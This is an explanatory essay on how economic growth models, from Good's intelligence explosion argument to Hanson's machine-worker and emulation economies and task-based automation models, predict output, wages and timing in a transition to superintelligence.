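# What economic models can and cannot predict about the transition to superintelligence

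## What the models are asked to predict, and the terms they use

Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. A period of fast economic change may precede it. Since at least the 1990s, economists and forecasters have tried to describe such a period with models of growth, wages and population in which software does work that people now do. Some of these models predict that the world economy would double within months, while others, built from much the same textbook equations, predict growth not far from today's.

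The period at issue runs from AI's first large economic effects to the start of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. How long this period would last is disputed, and the man who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion thought it would be very short.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought that this intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided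 the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's premises don't justify "unquestionably", because they leave open how much better each new machine would be and how much work it would take to design. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name two ways the explosion could fail: each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or progress may stall for lack of another input, such as computing power or data.

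The scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that nobody should bother to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a human-level machine would not pay. But he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence, which he valued at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes to the world. On that view, machines go from uneconomic to far more intelligent than people in one step, without a long period of competing with people for ordinary jobs. Most economic models of the transition start from the opposite assumption. They include copyable workers, which are AI systems or software copies of human minds that can do a person's job and that anyone can duplicate for the cost of the hardware.

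### Three things that go by the name of explosion

Good was writing about capability, meaning what a machine can do at all. Capability is hard to put into an equation because it has no agreed unit. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives chess as an example. The Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

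Many recent models therefore track something easier to count, the number of AI workers or their efficiency. Suppose a program can do a researcher's job, and a better version needs half the computing power. The same hardware can then run twice as many copies to work on the next improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop, in which better AI enlarges the research workforce that builds better AI. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the loop keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing hardware and other outside inputs stop growing.

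Ord objects that a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion", since its workers multiply without getting any smarter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that if a model treats research effort as a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power. In the resulting model, neither can substitute for the other. Extra copies cannot do the tasks that still need a human, and automating more tasks without adding copies spreads the same computing power more thinly.

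The third candidate is output. A growth explosion is a large, lasting rise in the growth rate of economic output, and it can occur with or without an intelligence explosion. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model both cases. If machines take over every task in producing goods and technology keeps improving at its usual pace, growth accelerates even without self-improving AI. In another of their examples, an AI's cognitive ability becomes unlimited in finite time, but output may barely respond because production also needs physical tasks. Output soars only if the AI makes those tasks far more productive too. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two explosions for a different reason. AI might become very good at the narrow skill of improving algorithms, and so speed up its own development, without getting much better at the broad range of things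 people pay for.

Predicting national income from a model of AI researchers multiplying inside a laboratory requires a further assumption, and so does inferring superintelligence from fast growth in national income. Much of the disagreement in this field is about these assumptions.

### The economics in small numbers

A production function is a rule that gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the function for the industrial age as

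$$Y = A\,F(K, L)$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as tools and buildings, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. For a concrete case, let $F$ be the square root of $K$ times $L$, and set $A$ to 1. A hundred tools and a hundred workers then make 100 units of output. Doubling both gives 200. Doubling only the workers gives 141, because each of them now has half as many tools.

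The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Here, one more worker adds about 0.50 units. In a competitive market, the wage equals this marginal product, because an employer who pays more loses money on the last person hired, and one who pays less loses staff to a rival. The hundred workers together earn 50 of the 100 units, so the labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to human workers, is a half.

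Korinek's equation for an economy with human-level AI replaces $L$ with $L + M$, where $M$ counts machines that can do anything a person can. If a hundred of these copyable workers are added while the tools stay at a hundred, the wage drops to 0.35 and the human share of income to a quarter, even though total output rises by 41%. If the tools double as well, the wage returns to 0.50, but the human share stays at a quarter. Whether copyable workers lower human pay therefore depends on what else grows along with them, and how fast.

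In the Malthusian mechanism, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, population grows when wages rise above what people need to survive. Suppose the hundred tools are instead a hundred fields, whose number is fixed, and a wage of 0.50 is just enough to live on. If technology then doubles, the wage rises to 1.00. People can afford more children, so the population grows and each worker has less land. Once there are 400 people, the wage is back at 0.50. Output has quadrupled, but no worker is better off. Korinek describes farming societies in this way and explains the industrial age as an escape from this mechanism. Technology and capital grew fast while population grew slowly, so wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. Copyable workers could bring the mechanism back, because adding one takes only hardware and not years of raising a child. Their subsistence wage would be the cost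 of running the software.

All this treats AI and people as interchangeable. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another in production. Precisely, it is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Imagine an economy with two equally important tasks, one for AI and one for people, and with total output starting at 1. Human work stays fixed while AI work grows:

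| Elasticity of substitution | AI does 10 times as much | AI does 1,000 times as much | AI work without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

When the elasticity is below one, the human task is a weak link, meaning that it limits total output because it is essential and hard to automate. In the top row, a thousandfold improvement in everything else only doubles production.

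The word "elasticity" on its own has a simpler meaning, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. In the economy of tools and workers, one per cent more workers gave half a per cent more output, an elasticity of 0.5. Models of AI research depend heavily on a particular elasticity of this kind. If AI software becomes one per cent more efficient, by what percentage does the pace of further improvement rise? Call the answer $r$. The standard equation is

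$$\dot{A} = kA^{r}$$

where $A$ is now the efficiency of the software, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of change and $k$ is a constant.

When $r$ equals one, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. An economy that grows at 3% a year, for example, doubles about every 23 years. When $r$ is above one, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Ord illustrates this with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers running on computers double the computers' speed in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the equation gives infinite speed at the end of year four.

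Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects an infinite value. It means that the equation must stop fitting at some earlier date, much as an exponential curve stops fitting a rabbit population when the grass runs out. A hyperbola may still describe the years before that better than any alternative. Ord also points out that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, say a week to train a new system, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. The value then stays finite however large the gain per round, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Aghion and colleagues make the same distinction for output, between growth rates that rise without bound but stay finite and output that becomes infinite by a fixed date.

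### Direction, size, order and date

Models of the transition make four kinds of prediction, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

A prediction of direction is a claim that something will rise or fall, such as that wages will fall. It usually needs the least information. In the two-task economy, knowing that the elasticity of substitution is below one is enough to conclude that AI work alone cannot raise output without limit. Still, whether wages rose or fell in the earlier example depended on whether the supply of tools kept up.

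A prediction of size puts a number on the change, such as growth of 45% a year, which would double output in less than two years. Sizes can be extremely sensitive to quantities that economists measure badly. In the two-task economy, output is capped at 2 times its starting level if the elasticity is 0.5, 16 times if it is 0.8, and 512 times if it is 0.9.

Some claims are about the order in which changes happen. Korinek suggests that if human-level AI comes soon, robots able to do any physical job will come later, which would put office work at risk before manual work. Such a claim depends on the relative speed of two developments, and it can turn out right even if both happen decades later than expected.

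Dates are the hardest thing to predict. In Solomonoff's model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinity in year four. If each doubling took 90% as long, it would reach infinity in year twenty, and if each took as long as the last, it never would. A forecaster looking at the first two or three doublings, with ordinary measurement error, could have trouble telling these cases apart. Good's own forecasts illustrate the difficulty. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. Three years later he allowed more time, writing that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century (quoted in Vernor Vinge's 1993 *Technological Singularity*).

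Those missed dates do not refute the argument about machines designing machines, because it was a conditional prediction, a claim about what follows if stated assumptions hold. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, perhaps with a probability or a year. Nearly all the economic models yield conditional predictions. Korinek, for example, assumes that human-level AI will arrive and that capable robots will follow, and works out what happens to wages.

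Work by Cunningham and colleagues shows how conditional predictions relate to forecasts. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. Their conditional prediction is that, given their other estimates, AI progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough measurement of the actual figure since coding agents came into use is 9%, which they consider shaky, and they think the figure has been rising. Anyone who extrapolated that rise to name the year it would pass 15% would be making a forecast, and would need to defend the threshold, the measurement and the trend. Critics can also challenge a conditional prediction by showing that its conclusion does not follow or that its assumptions are too unrealistic to be useful.

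Researchers hold four positions on how far the models can be trusted. The economist Robin Hanson holds that ordinary economics still applies, even to a world of emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, close enough to do those people's work. Growth economists such as Aghion and colleagues argue that output depends on what is left to automate, because the tasks machines do badly limit the gains from those they do well. Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues, and others model AI research before the wider economy, because AI may speed up its own development before it transforms everything else. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that models fitted to human economies will mislead, because nobody in recorded history could reinvest the proceeds of growth in a better brain.

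## Hanson's case: ordinary economics applied to copied minds

Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s that machines able to replace workers could make the world economy double in months or even weeks. However, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he thought it unlikely that any single technology could quickly speed up growth. Most production needs many things at once, such as land, energy, specialised machines, trained staff and regulatory approval, so when one improves, the others hold output back. Even nearly free electricity would change little in the short run, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. To raise growth a great deal, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment, including the least promising projects that still get funded.

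Machine labour could meet that condition, because every kind of production uses labour. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an essay for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimated that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a small part of the economy. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of American output.

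Copying workers would end the shortage of labour, but the hardware, power, cooling and space each copy needs would stay scarce and have to be paid for. Investors will keep making copies until a new one earns no more than it costs. This reasoning doesn't depend on what a worker is made of, and economists have known since at least David Ricardo in 1821 that machines able to replace labour could transform wages and population. Hanson thinks the reasoning doesn't depend much on the workers' legal status either. Machine workers might be slaves, free minds that rent their bodies and face eviction, or debtors that face repossession. In each case they have to earn their running costs, and competition from further copies keeps them from earning much more.

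### The 1998 model, step by step

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998) builds this reasoning into a textbook growth model. The production function is

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

As before, $Y$ is output and $A$ is technology. $M$ counts ordinary computers, and $K$ is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Labour $L$ is the sum of human workers $H$ and machine workers $U$, which are computers that do a person's job. (Korinek's equation used $M$ for what Hanson calls $U$.) Each exponent is an elasticity, so one per cent more labour raises output by $\alpha$ per cent.

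A computer costs $P$ units of output, whether it runs an ordinary program or a worker. Hanson takes the growth of technology, the growth of the human population and the fall in $P$ as given. He also assumes that investors demand a steady rate of return, $I$.

The wage is again the marginal product of labour, here $\alpha Y/L$. While machine workers are too expensive to use, $L$ is the number of people, so the wage rises with output per person, as it did in the industrial age.

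Now take an investor choosing between a building and a computer. The building only has to earn the normal return $I$. The computer has to earn more, because it loses value as newer ones get cheaper. If computer prices fall at rate $d$, a computer must earn

$$P\,(I + d)$$

each year. Suppose the normal return is 5% and prices halve every two years, which makes $d$ about 35%. A computer that costs 1,000 dollars then has to bring in about 400 dollars a year.

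As $P$ falls, a computer eventually becomes able to earn $P(I+d)$ by doing a person's job. Investors then shift money between ordinary computers and machine workers until both earn the same. A machine worker's wage is therefore also $P(I+d)$, and a human competing for the same job earns no more. Since $I$ and $d$ are constant, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices.

Machine workers can still cover their costs as their wages fall, because the rent on their hardware falls at the same rate. Their wages could therefore fall below what a person needs to buy food and survive.

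To find the growth rate, add up how fast each input grows, weighted by its exponent. Write $g$ for the growth of output, $g_A$ for the growth of technology and $n$ for the growth of the human population. Other capital grows at $g$, because investors keep adding to it until its return is back at $I$. The stock of computers grows faster, at $g+d$, because their falling price makes more of them worth buying. Before machine workers arrive, labour grows only at $n$, so

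$$g = g_A + \alpha n + \beta g + \gamma (g+d) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{g_A + \alpha n + \gamma d}{1-\beta-\gamma}$$

Once machines do nearly all the work, labour grows at $g+d$ like any other use of computers, and the equation becomes

$$g = \frac{g_A + (\alpha+\gamma)\, d}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}$$

Hanson's example sets $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.02$. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years:

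$$\text{before: } \frac{0.01+0.25\times0.015+0.02\times0.347}{0.48}\approx 4.3\% \qquad \text{after: } \frac{0.01+0.27\times0.347}{0.23}\approx 45\%$$

In Hanson's model, the time output takes to double falls from 16 years to 18 months. Most of the change comes from the numerator of the growth-rate formula, which becomes five times larger because falling computer prices have a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.02. The denominator roughly halves because extra output can buy new workers along with new machines, so labour no longer lags behind the rest of the economy.

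Wages halve every two years in this economy, and the number of machine workers grows at $g+d$, or about 80% a year. (These are continuously compounded rates. Over a calendar year, output rises by 57% and the machine workforce more than doubles.) The wage bill still grows by 45% a year, because the workforce expands much faster than pay shrinks. People can share in the growth by owning capital, and if they keep a constant fraction of the capital, their income per head rises rapidly while their wages become negligible.

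### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. He chose strongly diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative, and he notes that growth theorists often assume that doubling every input at least doubles output. The choice matters because the machine economy's growth rate is a fraction whose denominator is one minus this sum. If the exponents added up to one, the denominator would be zero and the model would have no steady growth rate. When Hanson raises each exponent by a fifth, and slows technological progress so that growth before machine workers stays about the same, the doubling time in the machine economy falls from 18 months to less than six.

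Wages depend more on whether customers insist on a real human for some services, perhaps because being served by one carries status. If they do, and human labour keeps a weight of 0.05 instead of dropping to zero, growth slows somewhat but human wages rise with world output.

| Case in Hanson's model | Growth of output per year | Doubling time | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years | rise 2.8% a year |
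| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months | halve every two years |
| Human-only jobs keep a weight of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months | rise about 30% a year |
| Machines can do every job, all exponents a fifth higher | about 150% | under 6 months | halve every two years |

When some jobs remain human-only, wages rise from a lower starting point because the weight of human labour has dropped by four-fifths. At 30% growth a year, they would make up the loss in between five and six years. So if a few jobs stay human, the prediction of fast growth holds up well, but the prediction about wages reverses.

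All these cases assume that technology improves on a fixed schedule, however large the economy becomes. Hanson also tries learning by doing, in which general technology improves with the total amount produced so far, and computers get cheaper with accumulated use. Growth is then

$$g = \frac{\tilde\alpha\, n}{1-\beta-\varphi-\tilde\gamma/(1-\psi)}$$

where $\tilde\alpha$ and $\tilde\gamma$ are the weights of human labour and of computers, and $\varphi$ and $\psi$ measure how strongly experience improves technology and cheapens computers. Hanson sets $\varphi=0.23$ and $\psi=0.89$, because those values reproduce the familiar doubling time of 16 years. He then moves a little of labour's weight from people to machines. At 0.241 instead of 0.25, output doubles every 13 months. (With technology on a fixed schedule, the same shift only shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 14.) At 0.24 no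 steady solution exists, and growth keeps accelerating.

This happens because the last term of the formula divides the weight of computers by $1-\psi$, which is 0.11, and so multiplies it by about nine. Moving one hundredth of weight to machines therefore subtracts 0.09 from the denominator, which was only 0.088. Hanson chose the two learning parameters to match existing growth rates, and those values happen to put the model very close to the point where it breaks down. The result is therefore not a forecast that automating a twenty-fifth of human labour would set off a growth explosion. But it does undermine any precise growth figure, including his 45%, because adding learning by doing, an ordinary assumption in economics, makes a finite growth rate unlimited.

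### When machines take over jobs one at a time

In the basic model, machines go from doing none of the human jobs to being able to do all of them. Hanson's next version makes this change gradual by placing jobs on a continuous range, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs below some border, people do the rest, and the border moves up as computers get cheaper.

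Computers now replace people in some jobs, but jobs complement each other, so when computers do their share more cheaply, the remaining human jobs become more valuable. *Economics Of The Singularity* gives the example of the car industry in the 1920s, when mass production raised the pay of machinists and car designers, while saddle makers and stable hands lost out.

In the border job, employers are indifferent between a person and a computer. If a person is three times as productive as a computer in that job, the human wage is three times the cost of renting a computer. Cheaper computers lower the human wage directly, but they also move people into jobs where their advantage over computers is larger, which raises it. Early on, when computers do few jobs, the second effect is larger and wages rise with the economy. If the human advantage has a ceiling, people eventually run out of jobs where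 their advantage is larger, and wages fall almost as fast as computer prices. If the advantage keeps growing steeply enough all the way to the last job, wages can rise indefinitely.

Hanson works out how quickly the border might move if the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year. Machines' share of all jobs then rises from a quarter to three-quarters in four years. In that time, computer prices fall to a quarter of their old level and the human advantage at the border triples, so the wage falls to about three-quarters of its starting level, even though output per person more than doubles.

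This version answers an obvious objection to the 1998 model, that machines have been replacing workers for two centuries while wages went up. The same equations can produce a long rise in wages followed by a fall, so rising wages today are weak evidence that wages will keep rising. Hanson admits that the model doesn't allow for new kinds of jobs, which could matter here.

### The argument from past growth modes

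Hanson expected readers to dismiss growth of 45% a year because it is so far outside experience. He replied that the growth rate has jumped by larger factors before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time, the data are estimates of population, which the economic historian Brad DeLong had converted into output by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth, with transitions between them, describe the series well.

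| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output in this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The model's doubling time for industry is shorter than the roughly 15 years the world economy actually takes to double, because in the model the shift from farming to industry is slow and still under way. The comparison for hunting is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

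If another mode arrives and the speed-up is again between 140 and 250 times, the economy will double every one to two weeks. Hanson remarked on how precise this estimate looks, but the precision comes from the choice of model. He also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. That model has the same number of free parameters as the three-mode model and an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7%, so the data don't clearly favour the faster forecast.

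Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the next hundred years with what happened. World output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The model he preferred predicted 22-fold growth, because it had the new growth rate almost right but put the transition to industry 40 years too late. Hanson concluded that the timing estimates are less reliable than the growth rates. His candidate dates for the next transition range from 1963, which had already passed, to 2162.

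A pattern of only three speed-ups, one of them based on the size of animal brains, is weak evidence on its own. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes only that it "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. The pattern is more persuasive with an explanation of why growth jumped. Hanson's simplest explanation is that each mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology, which only the previous mode could build.

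*Brain emulation economies* (2015) adds an account of what held growth back in each era. Foragers could easily have more children, but they struggled to find new sources of food. Farmers could add people and tools but not good land. Industrial economies have enough land and can build machines quickly, but they can't raise the number of skilled workers nearly as fast. Machine workers would remove that limit, and the economy could then grow by making more workers and machines until raw materials or space ran short. On this account, the 1998 model describes what happens when the third limit is removed. If it is right, the earlier speed-ups show that removing a limit can have effects this large, but they don't show that copyable workers will come next.

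### *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a society built on these ideas. The book assumes that emulations, or ems, have become cheap, and applies standard results from economics, physics, computer science and other fields to one part of em life after another. It mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), an earlier conference talk, gives Hanson's reasons for this choice: economists predict best when they analyze supply and demand, and the analysis gives a reference point for judging what a regulation would change. He doesn't expect a world without regulation or concentrated power. In a later talk about the book, he calls the scenario his best guess about what would happen "if we did the least to avoid it". He also leaves out the transition because he thinks people who are used to their world behave more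 predictably.

Hanson's estimate that the em economy doubles every few weeks comes from the growth modes and from the time that factories today would need to produce their own mass in new equipment, not from the 1998 model. The 1998 model lets capital appear instantly, and diminishing returns limit growth. In the factory argument, production time limits growth. If factories can make the workers as well as the machines, the economy can double about as fast as factories can copy themselves. The two arguments both predict fast growth despite these differences, which gives the prediction some support, though the 1998 model gives a doubling time of 18 months on cautious assumptions and the factory argument gives a few weeks.

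An audience member in 2012 asked whether such growth would tear society apart. Hanson replied that a society's ability to adapt is one of the limits on growth. If ems couldn't cope with a monthly doubling, the economy would grow more slowly. That is a fair answer, but it makes the few-week figure depend on institutions adapting faster than any have so far.

Hanson predicts that almost all em wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities, once about 1,000 people have been scanned and compete for jobs. He gives two conditions, in a passage of his book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for Econlib: enough ems must be willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and they must not have organised to avoid competing with each other. Later sections cover objections to both. Wages would also become more equal. A talented lawyer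 earns more than a janitor today partly because talented lawyers are rare, but anyone could copy the best lawyer as cheaply as the best janitor. Employers would therefore use more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

An employer can also spend heavily on training a few ems and then copy the one that turns out best. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 or so most productive people, and he calls the copies of any one person a clan. Many workers would be short-lived. A plumber might split into a thousand copies in the morning, each of which would do a two-hour job. Only one would continue to the next day, and it would remember a life of leisure even though the copies together spent almost all their hours working.

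Hanson's predictions about cities combine economics with physics. *Brain emulation economies* reports that when a city's population doubles, output per person rises by about 10%, but traffic congestion costs per person rise by 34%. Cities stop growing when the costs outweigh the gains. Ems could meet in virtual reality without travelling, which would remove most of the congestion, so their cities should be far larger. Distance would still matter, because signals can't travel faster than light and an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human notices delays a thousand times shorter. Two such ems could meet without a noticeable lag only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other. Hanson concludes that most ems would live in a few very dense cities.

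Hanson guesses that a typical em would run at that speed, a thousand times human. Faster ems would have to crowd even closer together, and much slower ones would see their jobs change mid-career. If the economy doubled every month, a typical em would live through most of a century between doublings, so its world would seem more stable to it than ours does to us. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two of calendar time.

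Humans can't earn a living in this world, but they start out owning its capital. Hanson expects their share of total wealth to fall but the amount they own to grow very fast, provided ems respect their property, a condition that a later section examines. Anyone who owns nothing but their ability to work would need insurance or help from others. The share of world income paid as wages rises, with nearly all of it going to ems, while the labour share, which counts only human workers, falls to almost nothing.

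Caplan admired the book but complained of "overconfident claims that range from speculative to insane". The method is open to that criticism because the steps depend on one another, even if each is a reasonable use of a standard result. The prediction about cities depends on the guess about speed, which assumes that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, and all of it assumes that competition continues. The broad claims about growth and wages deserve more confidence than the details of em life because they rest on fewer assumptions.

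### Which results need emulations

In the 1998 model, $U$ counts any machine that can do a person's job at the price of a computer, so the results about growth, wages and the number of workers apply to every kind of copyable worker, not only brain emulations. The argument from growth modes is just as general. Hanson, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, names AI as the most likely cause of the next transition, perhaps as brain emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms".

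*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from the research group Epoch AI, applies similar reasoning to AI workers in general. It argues that wages could fall because AI workers may multiply faster than the physical capital they need. For example, the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. In the 1998 model, by contrast, investors add other capital as fast as output grows, and wages fall because computers get cheaper. Both mechanisms could operate together.

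In his 2012 talk, Hanson sorted his predictions by what they require. Some, such as bigger organisations and more specialised jobs, require only a large, rich economy. Others hold for any worker that exists as a digital file. Such a worker can travel as data and last as long as someone pays for its upkeep, and one round of training serves all its copies. None of these predictions requires machines to become smarter than people. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson stresses that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans would be enough for very rapid growth.

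Emulations do strengthen one economic prediction, that the change would be abrupt. The same essay compares jobs to a landscape in which height is the human advantage and the rising sea is better and cheaper machines. Emulations of human brains would be about equally good, relative to people, at most mental jobs, so their landscape is a wide plateau. A small further rise in the water floods nearly all of it at once. Other kinds of AI may be far better than people at some jobs and far worse at others. They would take over jobs more gradually, as in the version of the model with a continuous range of jobs, and wages could rise for longer before falling.

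The detailed social predictions depend almost entirely on the minds being emulations. Ems would fall in love, form teams and wear out after a subjective century or so because they are copies of people. Hanson also assumes that nobody understands emulations well enough to redesign them, so an owner can copy one, pause it or change its speed, but can't combine one person's skills with another's. That keeps the workforce close to human for the whole era, which is a large part of why he can use what economists know about humans. He assumes too that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when the first ems arrive. If other AI reached that level first, employers might have little use for ems, and the clans and em cities might never form, though the 1998 model would still apply.

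## The growth economists' case: output depends on what is left to automate

In one version of Hanson's 1998 model, output grows by 31% a year even though a few jobs can never be automated. His production function sets the elasticity of substitution between inputs to one, so enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. Most growth economists who study AI assume a lower elasticity, which means that any essential job only people can do limits output.

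These economists think growth theory gives reliable conditional predictions about AI. If machines can do every essential task, nearly all the standard models predict much faster growth. If people still have to do some essential tasks, output can still rise a great deal, but growth eventually slows to the pace at which people get better at those tasks. They disagree about how far output could rise before growth slows, and how long that rise would take.

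### How the remaining tasks cap output

The limit is easiest to calculate when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Let $s$ be the share of income that goes, before automation, to the tasks that will stay with people. Let $H$ be the amount of work done in those tasks and $M$ the amount done in all the others, both starting at 1. Output is then

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{s}{H} + \frac{1-s}{M}$$

As machines raise $M$ without limit, the last term shrinks to zero and output approaches $H/s$. If human work stays the same, output can rise by a factor of at most $1/s$. That factor is 2 if half of the economy stays with people, 10 if a tenth does, and 100 if a hundredth does. With an elasticity of one, the equation becomes $Y = H^{s}M^{1-s}$, and output has no ceiling.

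Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula for the ceiling, $(1/s)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. They apply it to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value they prefer. Unlimited output from all work done at computers, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

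These figures assume that no workers move into the remaining tasks. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that the freed workers do move. If a tenth of tasks remain, ten times as many people can work on each, and at an elasticity of 0.5 output rises 100 times instead of 10. The table gives the largest possible rise in output when machine work is unlimited.

| Share left to people | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move |
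|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The columns in which workers stay in their occupations are more realistic for the first year or two after a sudden wave of automation, since a programmer needs time to retrain as an electrician. Over a few decades, the other columns are more realistic.

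The ceilings also don't determine how fast output rises. A tenfold rise would mean growth of 26% a year if it took ten years, but less than 5% a year if it took fifty. Output could therefore grow very fast for a period even with a weak link.

### The task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the line between human and machine tasks moves. Production requires a long list of tasks. People do each task until machines take it over, and capital does it from then on. With $\beta$ as the share of tasks that machines have taken over, and an elasticity of 0.5, income divides between capital and labour like this:

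$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{2} \div \frac{K}{L}$$

Suppose machines do half the tasks and there are two units of capital per worker. Capital earns a third of all income. If capital per worker doubles and no more tasks are automated, capital's share falls to a fifth, because the things machines make fall in price and people don't buy enough more of them to offset the drop. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while services that improve slowly take up more of it. To bring capital's share back to a third, machines would have to do about 59% of tasks.

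Automation thus raises capital's share of income, while capital accumulation lowers it. Aghion and colleagues use these opposing effects to explain how automation could continue throughout the twentieth century while growth and income shares stayed roughly constant. In an earlier model by the economist Joseph Zeira, with an elasticity of one, growth and capital's share would have kept rising.

The model can even produce steady growth with almost everything automated. At an elasticity of 0.5, if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, the economy settles into growth of 2% a year. As people move into fewer tasks, each of those tasks gets more labour. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, people still earn about two-thirds of income after machines have taken over nearly every task, because the remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

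Exponential growth is faster when machines take over the remaining tasks at a higher rate. The same holds for automation in research, which lets a fixed number of scientists concentrate on fewer tasks. A single wave of automation raises output but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate, unless the elasticity is one. In that case, the growth rate is $g/(1-a)$, where $g$ is the growth of technology and $a$ is the share of production tasks that machines do, so moving from one-third to two-thirds automation doubles the growth rate.

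For output to become infinite by a fixed date, the feedback has to be stronger. Better technology must raise output, which pays for more machines, which speed up research. With an elasticity below one, machines need to do every task in this loop, since otherwise the human tasks slow it down. With an elasticity of one, partial automation can be enough. If output rises in proportion to technology, the condition is

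$$\frac{b}{(1-a)(1-\varphi)} > 1$$

where $b$ is the share of research tasks that machines do. The number $\varphi$ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if they make them harder, for example because researchers find the easiest ideas first. If $a$, $b$ and $\varphi$ are all one-half, the left side equals 2 and the condition holds.

That value of $\varphi$ is optimistic. Jones and Tonetti use −2, taken from earlier research on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With that value, automating half the work gives only one-third. If machines do equal shares of production and research, each share must exceed three-quarters.

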